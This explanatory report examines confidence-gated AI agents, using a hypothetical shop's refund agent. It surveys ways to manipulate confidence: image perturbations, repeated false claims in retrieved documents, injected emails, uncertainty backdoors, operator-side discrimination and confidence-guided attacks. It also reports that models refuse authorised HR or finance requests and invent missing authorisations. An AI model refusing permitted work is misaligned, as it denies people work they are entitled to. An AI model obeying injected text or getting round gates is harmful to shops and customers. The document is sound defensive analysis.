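Newer models seem better at continuing to report low confidence under pressure. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gave several models clinical transcripts that contained no information about the patient's pain, then used appeals to authority and urgency to push them into giving a pain score. When the models did give a score, their stated confidence was still low, averaging 16% for Claude Haiku, 17% for DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 27% for GPT-5.2. A gate that blocks low-confidence answers would have stopped them. But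 the prompts pushed the models to answer, not to report high confidence, and uncertainty is easier to recognize when the transcript contains no relevant information.

Persuasion over several turns can also lower confidence. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models' stated confidence declined gradually before they abandoned a belief, so falling confidence might warn the shop that a customer is persuading its agent to change its mind. However, in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models were easier to persuade when they also had to state their confidence. One explanation in the paper is that stating a number brings out hidden doubts.

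### A photograph that changes only the confidence

The clearest evidence that an attacker can raise confidence in wrong answers comes from models that read images, such as a customer's photograph of a receipt. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people can barely see. They kept an altered image only if the model's answer stayed the same to the last character.

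Researchers tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about pictures. Each test paired one model with one question set and used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The seven confidence signals included token probability and several hidden-state probes. Before the attack, the median AUROC across the signals was between 0.72 and 0.83 in each test. The attack lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones, and the median fell to 0.09 or less in every test. Of the 84 combinations of signal, model and question set, 83 fell below 0.5, which is chance level, and the other was 0.52.

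This is possible because the answer and the confidence are separate outputs of the same network. Suppose the agent reads one date correctly with 80% confidence and another incorrectly with 40%. If tiny changes to the photographs can move the first score anywhere between 20% and 95%, and the second anywhere between 15% and 90%, an attacker can make the right date score 20% and the wrong one 90%. With this much overlap, no threshold reliably separates the two dates. When the team also kept the model's full distribution over next tokens close to the original, 62% of the effect remained, so the attack did not depend only on shifting probability among the tokens that the model didn't choose.

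They then tested a gate that read the model's hidden states, with a threshold that released 10% of wrong answers in normal use. Under attack, it released up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously held back, so in the worst case it would release about 86% of all wrong answers. After adjusting for how often the models are normally wrong, they found that the system was less accurate with the gate than without it.

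The main attack assumes that the attacker knows which answers are right. When the attack instead used the model's original confidence to guess which answers were right, AUROC still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two signals that could be tested this way. A dishonest customer already knows their own claim is false, so they need only raise the score.

A bigger obstacle is that the attack needs access to the model's internals to work out which pixels to change, so it applies most directly to organizations that run an open model. The main results also don't cover stated confidence and sample agreement, the signals that most developers of commercial applications have to rely on.

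### Whoever writes what the model reads

An email, a web page or a stored document can make a model confidently wrong just by repeating a wrong answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, then asked them again after inserting text that asserted the same wrong answer six times.

| What the model read before answering again | Right answers that became wrong |
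|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10% |
| Neutral reminders of similar length | 20% |
| Repeated assertion of an option that doesn't exist | 15% |
| Repeated wrong answer, no source given | 67% |
| Repeated wrong answer, from a panel of experts | 79% |
| Repeated wrong answer, as a retrieved reference | 80% |

When the models switched to a wrong answer, they gave it an average probability of about 92%, which is above the shop's threshold. Simple recalibration did not restore the original answer. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the text that had caused the switch, so reading them wouldn't help an employee much. Like the false facts that leave entropy unchanged, this text contains no instruction for an injection filter to find.

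The retrieved-reference result is the most worrying for agents, because many applications present documents to the model this way. Repetition can also have the effect of independent agreement. Hu and Qu found that repeating one claim could persuade a model more than attributing it to several speakers. The models they tested were small, but size may not solve the problem, since the larger Qwen models were more susceptible than the smaller ones.

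An injected email could also tell the agent to report high confidence. Obadinma and Zhu's results with plain requests suggest this might work, but they put the requests in the user's question or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), not in a document the model was reading. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in emails might ignore the request. Neither they nor Hu and Qu tested an email that both hijacks an agent and raises its stated confidence, the combination the shop has most reason to fear.

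An attacker can benefit from lowering a model's confidence when a system hides low-confidence results. Obadinma and Zhu give the example of a lawyer whose software shows only the past cases that a model confidently rates as relevant. Someone who can edit the database could reword a damaging case so that its score falls below the threshold and the lawyer doesn't see it.

This kind of attack takes less work when the attacker can change text that is shared across many questions. Obadinma and Zhu searched for a single addition to the system prompt that would lower confidence on every later question, even when the user had done nothing unusual. An attacker might achieve the same effect through worked examples that a developer copies from a public collection. The most effective version lowered Llama 3 8B's average confidence by 10 points, and by as much as 30 in one setting, but barely affected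 GPT-3.5. A version that reads like ordinary English lowered confidence by 3 points on Llama and 7 points on GPT-3.5.

The researchers tested several standard defences against the readable version of the attack, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Rewording the prompt or adding random changes to it often failed to restore the original confidence, and also changed the confidence on unaltered prompts. In one setting, rewording raised average confidence on unaltered questions by 25 points. A perplexity filter and LLM-Guard, an off-the-shelf tool, let most of the altered prompts through. Defences that rework the input are poorly suited to this problem because the shop needs a stable score, and rewording can itself change the score.

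### The supplier of the model

A company that downloads an open model has to trust whoever last modified it. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, showed that further training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When triggered, their backdoor made the model uncertain but almost never changed its preferred answer.

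On a question with six options, a model might normally put 95% of its probability on one option and 1% on each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.28. After the trigger, it might put 18% on the same option and 16.4% on each of the others, which raises the entropy to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options. The model still gives the same answer, so a test that checks only accuracy would not detect the change.

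Zeng and colleagues planted the backdoor in four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, using 2,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the trigger raised the model's uncertainty by any amount, so the success rates don't measure the size of the effect. With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97% for the fourth. Triggers based on phrasing or style also worked in most settings. The backdoor carried over less well to new conditions in Mistral 7B, where the success rate fell to 77% when the prompt asked for reasoning first and to 57% on medical questions.

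This work is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that someone could corrupt a model's uncertainty separately from its answers. It concerns token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The team tested only increases in uncertainty, whereas a fraudster would want a trigger that makes the refund agent certain. The training pushes the probabilities towards a pattern the attacker chooses, and there is no obvious reason that pattern couldn't be a confident one, but the experiments don't show it.

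### The operator of the service

The organisation that runs the gate can also misuse it. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants, but would risk a discrimination case by rejecting them openly, could make its model "uncertain" about them and send them through a slow manual review until they give up. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) built this attack, which they call Mirage, and an audit to detect it. They tested both on ordinary classifiers, not language models.

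In one experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The team retrained it to have low confidence about people under 35 with poor credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements, who made up about 2% of the data. The training aimed for 60% confidence in the correct outcome, just enough to keep the prediction right. Accuracy stayed at about 92% overall and 94% for the targeted group, so an accuracy audit would not have detected the change.

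The lender's attack shows up in the model's calibration, because a model that is right about a group 94% of the time should not be only 60% confident about it. The group was so small that the overall calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, which might escape notice. The audit therefore checks each band of confidence separately. In the band that the attack targeted, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.11 for the loan model and 0.58 for an image classifier.

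An operator could cheat such an audit by submitting invented scores or a different model. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove the scores came from a particular model without revealing how the model works. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model. For a much larger image model, they estimated 333 seconds per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images on their laptop.

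The audit can detect the manipulation only if the auditor's data include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. Milder manipulation is harder to detect but also less useful to the lender. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often badly calibrated by accident.

A dishonest operator of a language model might not need to retrain it. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, a plain request in the system prompt lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 95% to 66%. The shop could add such a request only for customers from certain postcodes, or quietly set a higher threshold for them. An auditor would have to examine the instructions and the gate as well as the model.

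### What a published score tells an attacker

Even an accurate confidence score can help an attacker who can see it. Someone trying to fool a classifier by changing a few words normally learns only whether each attempt worked. With a confidence score, they also learn whether a failed attempt came closer. Similarly, a three-digit combination lock can take 1,000 tries to open, but it takes at most 30 if the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right.

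*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) measured this advantage on two small open models. The attacker substituted words in a text to change how the model classified it while keeping its meaning. The attacker saw only text, but could ask the model how confident it was and use the reply to guide the substitutions. The table compares this attack with SSPAttack, an earlier method that uses only the model's answers.

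| Model | Task | Success without confidence | Success with confidence | Queries per success without confidence | Queries per success with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Film reviews | 10% | 20% | 83 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | News topics | 27% | 31% | 153 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | True-or-false questions | 30% | 46% | 20 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | Film reviews | 14% | 18% | 73 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | News topics | 20% | 38% | 159 | 43 |
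| Mistral 7B | True-or-false questions | 31% | 39% | 21 | 11 |

Confidence helped in every case, and the successful attacks needed far fewer queries. The time savings were smaller, and on the true-or-false questions the whole attack took slightly longer than SSPAttack. Formento and colleagues expect better calibration to make such attacks stronger, but their results suggest that calibration doesn't have to be good for them to work. The largest gain on Llama was on the true-or-false questions, where confidence separated right from wrong answers only modestly (AUROC 0.66).

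This gives the shop a reason to leave the refund agent's percentage out of its replies to customers. A customer could still tell whether the score cleared the threshold, because some refunds are instant and others wait for an employee. That is less informative than a percentage, but it can still guide someone willing to send many versions of the same claim. The shop can limit how many claims one customer sends, but it can't limit how much an attacker practises on their own copy of an open model.

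### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Researchers tested most of the detectors described earlier only on fixed attacks, which were collected or generated without regard to the detector. For example, the first-token detector that caught 99% of GCG jailbreaks on Llama 2 was tested on prompts that weren't designed to keep first-token confidence high.

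A test on fixed attacks measures the share of a particular collection that the detector catches. An adaptive attacker doesn't choose at random from that collection. They need only one version that works and gets past the gate, and they can keep looking for it. If each new version has a 5% chance of escaping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 escapes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

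If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts and needs only one to succeed, a detector that catches 95% of attacks in a test would stop them only 8% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and 50 suspicious emails from one customer should attract attention. But Formento and colleagues' results show that an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than this estimate.

Obadinma and Zhu's study shows that a fixed test can make stated confidence look more robust than it is. Stated confidence fell by at most 5 points on the altered film reviews, but attacks that targeted confidence produced much larger falls in the same two models. Fixed tests have repeatedly misled researchers studying image classifiers in the same way, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues aimed a separate attack at each confidence signal they tested.

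They also trained a probe to resist the attack. This made the probe more robust, but only by removing the information that had made it useful.

A separate model that checked each answer did better than the internal signals when the attacker had to prepare images using only the original model. It became less reliable once the attacker could query it, and an attacker with full access defeated it as completely as it defeated the internal signals. A second model's score is more useful to the shop if customers can neither see the score nor run their own copy of that model.

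## What goes wrong when sensitive answers are gated on confidence?

A confidence gate can reduce mistakes on honest requests, but it is a poor way to decide who may receive sensitive information. At best, confidence estimates whether an answer is correct, and the person asking may be someone who should not get the correct answer. This problem remains even if the model is perfectly calibrated and nobody tampers with its score.

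### Answering above a threshold

Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold, such as the shop's 90%, and otherwise having it abstain or pass the case to someone else. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits Chow with showing in 1970 that the best rule is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds a level set by how bad a wrong answer is compared with abstaining.

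Two numbers describe how such a gate performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the model handles alone, and risk is the share of those that it gets wrong. If case $i$ has confidence $c_i$ and the threshold is $\tau$, then for $N$ cases

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}|}{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}.$$

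Suppose the refund agent handles 100 cases and gets 15 wrong. If the gate releases 70 of them, including 5 errors, coverage is 70% and risk is about 7%, down from 15%. The employee reviews the other 30 and finds 10 errors and 20 cases the agent got right. Holding back 30 cases at random would have left the risk at 15%, so the whole reduction comes from the score's discrimination.

Gating on confidence can work well on honest questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes a method that has models question themselves before they answer and withholds answers below a threshold of 0.90. Averaged over eleven models, it withheld answers to 12.3% of questions and cut wrong answers by 32.1% compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. That is about one fewer wrong answer for every three answers withheld, and some of the withheld answers would have been correct.

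The exchange can also be much worse, with more right answers lost than wrong ones avoided. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but right answers fell from 637 to 300. The prompt probably encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

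### Guaranteeing an error rate

A developer who picks a threshold because it gave few errors on a test sample may just have been lucky. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, replaces the observed error rate with a guarantee. If $n$ answers in the sample clear the threshold and $k$ of them are wrong, the true risk $R(\tau)$ satisfies

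$$R(\tau) \le \mathrm{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\; k+1,\; n-k)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The right-hand side, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. Shen sets $\delta$ to 5% and divides it by the number of thresholds tried, since trying many gives luck more chances. The procedure then chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the error budget. If there is none, every case goes to a person.

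Such guarantees need a lot of data. With no errors and only one threshold to test, the bound is $1-\delta^{1/n}$. The shop would need 29 released cases without an error to certify a risk of 10%, and 299 to certify 1%.

Shen tested stated confidence in eleven open models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on two question sets, one on school science and one on common misconceptions. Each of the 22 pairings of model and question set had 200 questions for setting the threshold. Three pairings qualified at a risk of 20%, and none qualified at 10%.

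| Model and questions | Answers released | Error rate without the gate | Error rate with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 21.5% | 14.2% |

The confidence score made much difference only in the last row. On science questions, the larger model was accurate enough to meet the budget without a gate. Larger models and larger samples would probably lead to more certificates, but better calibration alone would not. Shen proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the gate with the same choices of coverage and risk.

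The guarantee also holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the sample. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to the misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. An attacker's requests don't have to resemble the sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Instead of enforcing a threshold in code, a developer could tell the model what a mistake costs and let it decide when to abstain. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models can do this. The prompt offered one point for a right answer, a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and zero for abstaining. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if its expected score is at least zero:

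$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The model should answer if it is at least 50% sure when the penalty is 1, or at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100.

The team tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and the expert exam HLE, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct because a penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right. But their decisions about whether to answer should have changed, and these often contradicted their stated confidence. Telling the models to base this decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

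When the researchers applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves, scores improved for all ten models. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, after dividing by $1+\lambda$ to make the penalties comparable. All ten models still scored below zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The estimates were also badly calibrated on HLE. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with an expected calibration error of 0.50, which limited how much acting on its confidence could help.

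Other experiments show that confidence influences a model's decisions. Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident, and its abstention rate ranged from 7% to 66.5%. In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and their confidence in it, then asked them to commit to the answer or withdraw it. Confidence stated on a worded scale predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, by up to 0.26 AUROC. Token probabilities showed no consistent gap. So stated confidence may partly measure how willing a model is to stand by its answer.

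These findings are compatible if confidence affects which questions a model declines, while the stated penalty has little effect on how many. Moon's results suggest that the number depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The study gave 12 versions of small open models a scoring rule with an explicit threshold. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct.

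Larger models respond more to a confidence threshold in their instructions, but not reliably. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but still abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% sure. Those questions had four options, so a blind guess, with a 25% chance of being right, would have met the condition. For the refund agent, it would be safer to have the application compare the agent's stated confidence with the threshold than to ask the agent to be careful.

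### A right answer can be forbidden

Suppose the shop does this, and the agent's percentages are perfectly calibrated. One thousand people each ask for the delivery address on an order. Nine hundred of them placed the order, and the other hundred are strangers. The agent copies the address from the database, gets it right 99% of the time, and reports 99% confidence each time. A gate at 90% releases all 1,000 answers. The error rate is 1%, as the shop expected, but 99 of the hundred strangers have received a customer's real address.

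The gate worked correctly, but it measured confidence, while authorisation depends on who is asking and what they are allowed to have. In this example, confidence separates permitted answers from forbidden ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), and no threshold can improve that.

Gating on confidence lets through sensitive answers that the model knows well. An agent can copy a password from its files with near certainty, and a model can be just as confident about dangerous instructions it has learned well. When confidence does vary, the gate tends to stop the less harmful leaks. It would block a half-remembered password that doesn't work but release one that does. A more capable and better-calibrated model would make this worse, because it would be justifiably confident in more of the things it should keep secret.

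*Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a paper on abstention, distinguishes whether a question has an answer, whether the model can get it right, and whether the model should answer at all. Its method addresses only the second and assumes that the questions are safe to answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that even the first two need separate scores, because neither a measure of answerability nor a measure of correctness was enough alone. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains models to check permissions as they reason. It bases the decision to answer on the knowledge the request requires and the user's permissions, which a correctness score doesn't measure.

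*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can make authorisation decisions. It uses 135 pairs of tasks set in a fictional consulting firm. The two tasks in a pair have the same request, document and tool, but the action is authorised in only one. For example, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. In one task a verified colleague wrote the memo, and in the other an unverified outsider did. A model passes only if it acts in the authorised task and not in the other.

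Without information about authors and permissions, the two halves of a pair are identical to the model, so no score computed from the model, whether a stated percentage, a token probability, agreement between samples or a hidden-state probe, can tell them apart except by chance. Across ten leading models, the agents carried out both actions in 55% of pairs and neither in 34%, and passed only 5.8%. Agents commonly lack this information in practice. Siu and colleagues examined four open-source systems for running agents and found that none gave the model a list of what the user was allowed to do.

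When the researchers added each document's author and the session's permissions, the pass rate rose to 49%. The models could use this information, but not well enough for a shop to rely on them.

### When forbidden requests cause hesitation

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training might make a model less confident when it does answer one, which a gate could detect. The argument so far assumes instead that a model is as confident in a forbidden answer as in a permitted one. Some jailbreaks lowered the probability of a reply's first token on Llama 2, though others raised it on Vicuna. A gate might therefore catch some openly dangerous requests, even though correctness and authorisation are different properties.

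For ordinary business data, hesitation seems to depend more on how sensitive the data looks than on who may have it. Siu and colleagues examined 500 cases in which a model failed to carry out an authorised request. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive (for instance, because it was HR data), without mentioning any evidence about the user's permission. In another 12%, it claimed, with no basis in its input, that an authorisation was missing. Models most often declined both halves of a pair when the request involved HR, finance or client files, and least often when it would send data outside the firm.

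These were refusals, not confidence scores, so they don't show what a gate would have measured. But if confidence reflected the same caution, the gate would delay a manager entitled to see staff records and might release an ordinary-looking file to an outsider.

Some models avoided unauthorised actions mainly by carrying out fewer requests overall. Given full information about authors and permissions, GPT-5.4 and three other models declined 98% to 100% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but declined only 32% of unauthorised ones.

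*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a confidence gate on permissions. The researchers collected 14,682 decisions by 307 people about whether phone apps should get access to resources such as the camera or contacts. GPT-4o decided the same cases after reading a short statement of each person's privacy preferences, and the researchers measured its confidence by token probability. They then let it decide alone only if it was 100% confident in allowing access or at least 50% confident in denying it. Under this rule, it handled 64.3% of the cases and never allowed access that the user would have denied.

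This works better than the address example because the model's confidence was about whether the app should have access, not whether some piece of information was correct. But the model may have made no wrongful approvals because it approved very little. In about 30% of its automatic decisions, it denied access that the user would have allowed. Even for requests that were essential to what the user was trying to do, model and user agreed only 91% of the time, so it would be surprising if the model had approved many requests without a single wrongful approval. The reported results also come from the same data used to compare the thresholds, not from new cases.

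The main limitation for security is that Groschupp and colleagues assumed no app would try to trick the model. They explicitly excluded prompt injection and false statements in an app's description. Their result supports using confidence to decide which honest permission requests need a person's attention, but it does not show that the score would stay low for an app that lied about why it needed the camera.

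Researchers also disagree about whether permissions should depend on an agent's current state. Shi, Du and colleagues argue in *SoK* (2025) that fixed permissions suit agents badly because an agent's trustworthiness can change while it works, and they call for authorisation that adapts to risk. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) assumes that an attacker may control everything the model outputs, so it has software outside the model decide what the model may do. Those outputs include the model's stated confidence, so high confidence can't be a reason to grant access. Low confidence could still be a reason to withdraw access, which would keep some of the adaptability that Shi and colleagues want.

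### Most alarms are false

A score that detects attacks can still raise mostly false alarms, as with the jailbreak classifier on Vicuna, and the share of false alarms grows as attacks become rarer. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector catches 80% of the attacks but wrongly flags 5% of the other requests. It raises 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.6% of its alarms are real.

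In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests are attacks, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of honest requests, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this formula to four detectors.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, flags 5% of honest requests | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
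| Catches 40%, flags 5% of honest requests | 40 | 60 | 4,995 | 0.8% |
| Flags 5% of all requests at random | 5 | 95 | 4,995 | 0.1% |
| Catches 80%, flags 0.08% of honest requests | 80 | 20 | 80 | 50% |

Halving the detection rate triples the number of missed attacks, but the employees still have about 5,000 cases to review, so they would find it hard to tell from their workload that the detector had become worse. The third row shows the results if confidence is unrelated to whether a request is an attack, as in the address example. This detector produces as many false alarms as the first, so it seems to work just as well.

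For half of the alarms to be real, as in the last row, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08%, or one honest request in 1,250. Several of the jailbreak and injection detectors described earlier flagged 10% or more of harmless inputs in some tests. The figures also depend on how common attacks are. If one request in a hundred were an attack, 14% of the first detector's alarms would be real.

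A confidence gate has one advantage over a dedicated attack detector here, because some of its 4,995 false alarms would be ordinary mistakes worth catching, such as a misread purchase date. The shop may reasonably decide that correcting these mistakes justifies the reviews, but few of the cases reviewed would be attacks.

### The employee who gets the alarm

A gate that escalates cases depends on how well people review them. With the first detector, an employee who approved every flagged request without reading it would be right 98.4% of the time, which could encourage carelessness. If employees came to miss half of the attacks they were shown, the system would stop 40 attacks out of 100 instead of 80. Groschupp and colleagues warn that sending more decisions to users can tire or annoy them, and that tired users may decide arbitrarily. A stricter threshold could therefore make the shop less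 safe if it overloads the reviewers.

The employee may also see the model's confidence, and people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

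The team then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants saw a sign of high or low confidence with it, such as "85%" or "30%".

People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence 3.62, a real but tiny difference, so the confidence display changed their judgement little. They were also poor at spotting errors, rating right answers only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones. Once they learned whether an answer was right, their trust fell further on average if it had been marked as high confidence than if it had been marked as low.

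These participants judged a single screenshot, with nothing at stake. Trained employees who see hundreds of cases might learn how reliable the percentages are, but they might also come to depend on them. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI advising them reported high certainty. Among those who got no explanation, average confidence was 5.88 out of 7 when the AI reported high certainty and 5.68 when it reported low certainty.

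Hedging words would probably be no clearer than a number, because their interpretation varies between subjects and cultures, as *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) warns.

A clearer display would also need to show the employee what to check. Suppose a stranger asks for a delivery address. The agent is only 72% sure of it because the database contains two similar entries, so the gate holds the answer back. The employee sees the low accuracy score, confirms the address against the order, and sends it without checking whether the stranger should have it.

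## Which uses of the signal hold up?

The shop can keep asking its agent how sure it is, as long as the answer never determines who gets access to what. This suggests that the shop may add a check when the agent reports low confidence, but must never grant a permission based on high confidence.

The asymmetric rule depends on what would happen if the agent reported 100% confidence every time. It can't depend on how the developer phrases the threshold, because "release refunds at 90% or above" and "hold refunds below 90%" describe the same code. At the original shop, every refund the agent proposed would go out, to whatever card it named, because the shop had no other checks. To satisfy the rule, a shop must already have other checks that would make the results of constant 100% reports tolerable.

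Let $P$ be the set of actions that the shop's ordinary rules allow without review, $c(a)$ the agent's confidence in action $a$, and $\tau$ the threshold. The application then carries out these actions on its own:

$$E = \{a \in P : c(a) \ge \tau\} \subseteq P$$

An attacker can't make $E$ grow beyond $P$ by raising $c$. If $P$ contains only refunds of up to £100 to the card that paid for the order, the attacker can't get anything else without an employee's approval. But by raising $c$, the attacker can still get a dishonest £80 refund that the gate would have held back, so the shop has to choose $P$ as if the gate didn't exist.

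An attacker who lowers the model's confidence can still cause delay and expense. Suppose employees can review 60 cases a day and honest customers generate 40. If an attacker adds 50 low-confidence claims a day, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches five days' work after ten days. The shop can limit this by accepting one open claim per order. It should also make sure that employees review low-confidence cases. The legal software in Obadinma and Zhu's example instead hides such cases from the lawyer. Some checks also need a deadline, because a customer who wants to stop a parcel going to their old address can't wait five days.

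If a shop allows refunds of £500 when the agent reports 99% confidence and £100 otherwise, the limit is £500 for anyone who can raise the score. The shop can also create this problem gradually, by raising its limits after a year with few problems because the gate seems to be catching bad claims. The gate's record on honest mistakes is only weak evidence of how well it would stop attacks.

The main objection to the rule is that it wastes reviews. On honest requests, a confident agent is often less likely to be wrong, and the cost formula from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju would release many of the large refunds that the rule sends to an employee. If 2% of 1,000 monthly refunds exceed £100, the rule requires 20 reviews a month, which seems acceptable. A business with mostly large claims would need many more. It could reduce the number by tying higher limits to facts that nobody can change by writing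 an email, such as whether the returned item has reached the warehouse.

### The refund agent, redesigned

The redesign first limits the agent's access. The customer logs in to make a claim, and the application restricts the agent to that customer's orders while it handles the case, checking the restriction on every call. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

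The original refund tool let the agent name a card and an amount. The new one accepts only an order number and an item, and ordinary code looks up the price, the purchase date and the card used. If an injected instruction supplies a stranger's card number, the agent has nowhere to enter it.

The developer then sets spending limits in code and decides which actions need approval, based on how much harm they could do and whether the shop could undo them. Confidence comes last and affects only what is left:

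| Action | What ordinary code enforces | Who approves it | Effect of low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | The customer's own orders only | Nobody | None |
| Refund up to £100 | Original card, one refund per item, £2,000 a day for the whole shop | Nobody | An employee reviews it first |
| Refund above £100 | Original card, one refund per item | An employee, always | It moves up the review queue |
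| Change a delivery address | The customer's own unshipped orders only | The customer, on a separate screen | An employee reviews it first |
| Reveal another customer's details | The agent has no tool for this | Not available | None |

An attacker who controlled everything the agent wrote could send out at most £2,000 a day without an employee's approval, and only to cards that had been used for a purchase.

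Employees first see the cases the agent is least confident about, except that any case older than two days goes to the front. Every case waits until someone decides it, so the agent's confidence affects only how soon an employee sees a refund. If the shop approved whatever was left in the queue each evening, the refunds the agent was most confident about would again go through without review. The employee's screen should show who is asking, which card will receive the money and what the agent was unsure about, so that a low score doesn't lead them to check only accuracy.

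Of the three emails from the start, confidence helps with only the first. If the agent misreads the purchase date, the code uses the date in the order record instead. But the agent might still confuse two similar items on the order, and low confidence could then prompt a useful review. Hidden text that asks for a refund to a stranger's card fails because the tool has no field for a card. A request for another customer's address fails because the agent can't look it up.

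That help is still worth having. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks was the first to combine practitioners' votes with records of 6,639 real incidents. According to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post from a security company, misinformation ranked near the top in the incident records but near the bottom in the vote. The company concludes that the most expensive failures occur when something downstream relies on a wrong output, with no attacker involved. Victims may not notice or report attacks as readily as mistakes, so the records could overstate the difference.

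The new design doesn't stop a customer from lying about a broken kettle. It also doesn't control what the agent writes, so an injected email could still make the agent promise a £900 refund or include a link to a fraudulent site. The shop could use fixed templates for any message about money and remove links from all other messages.

### What official guidance recommends

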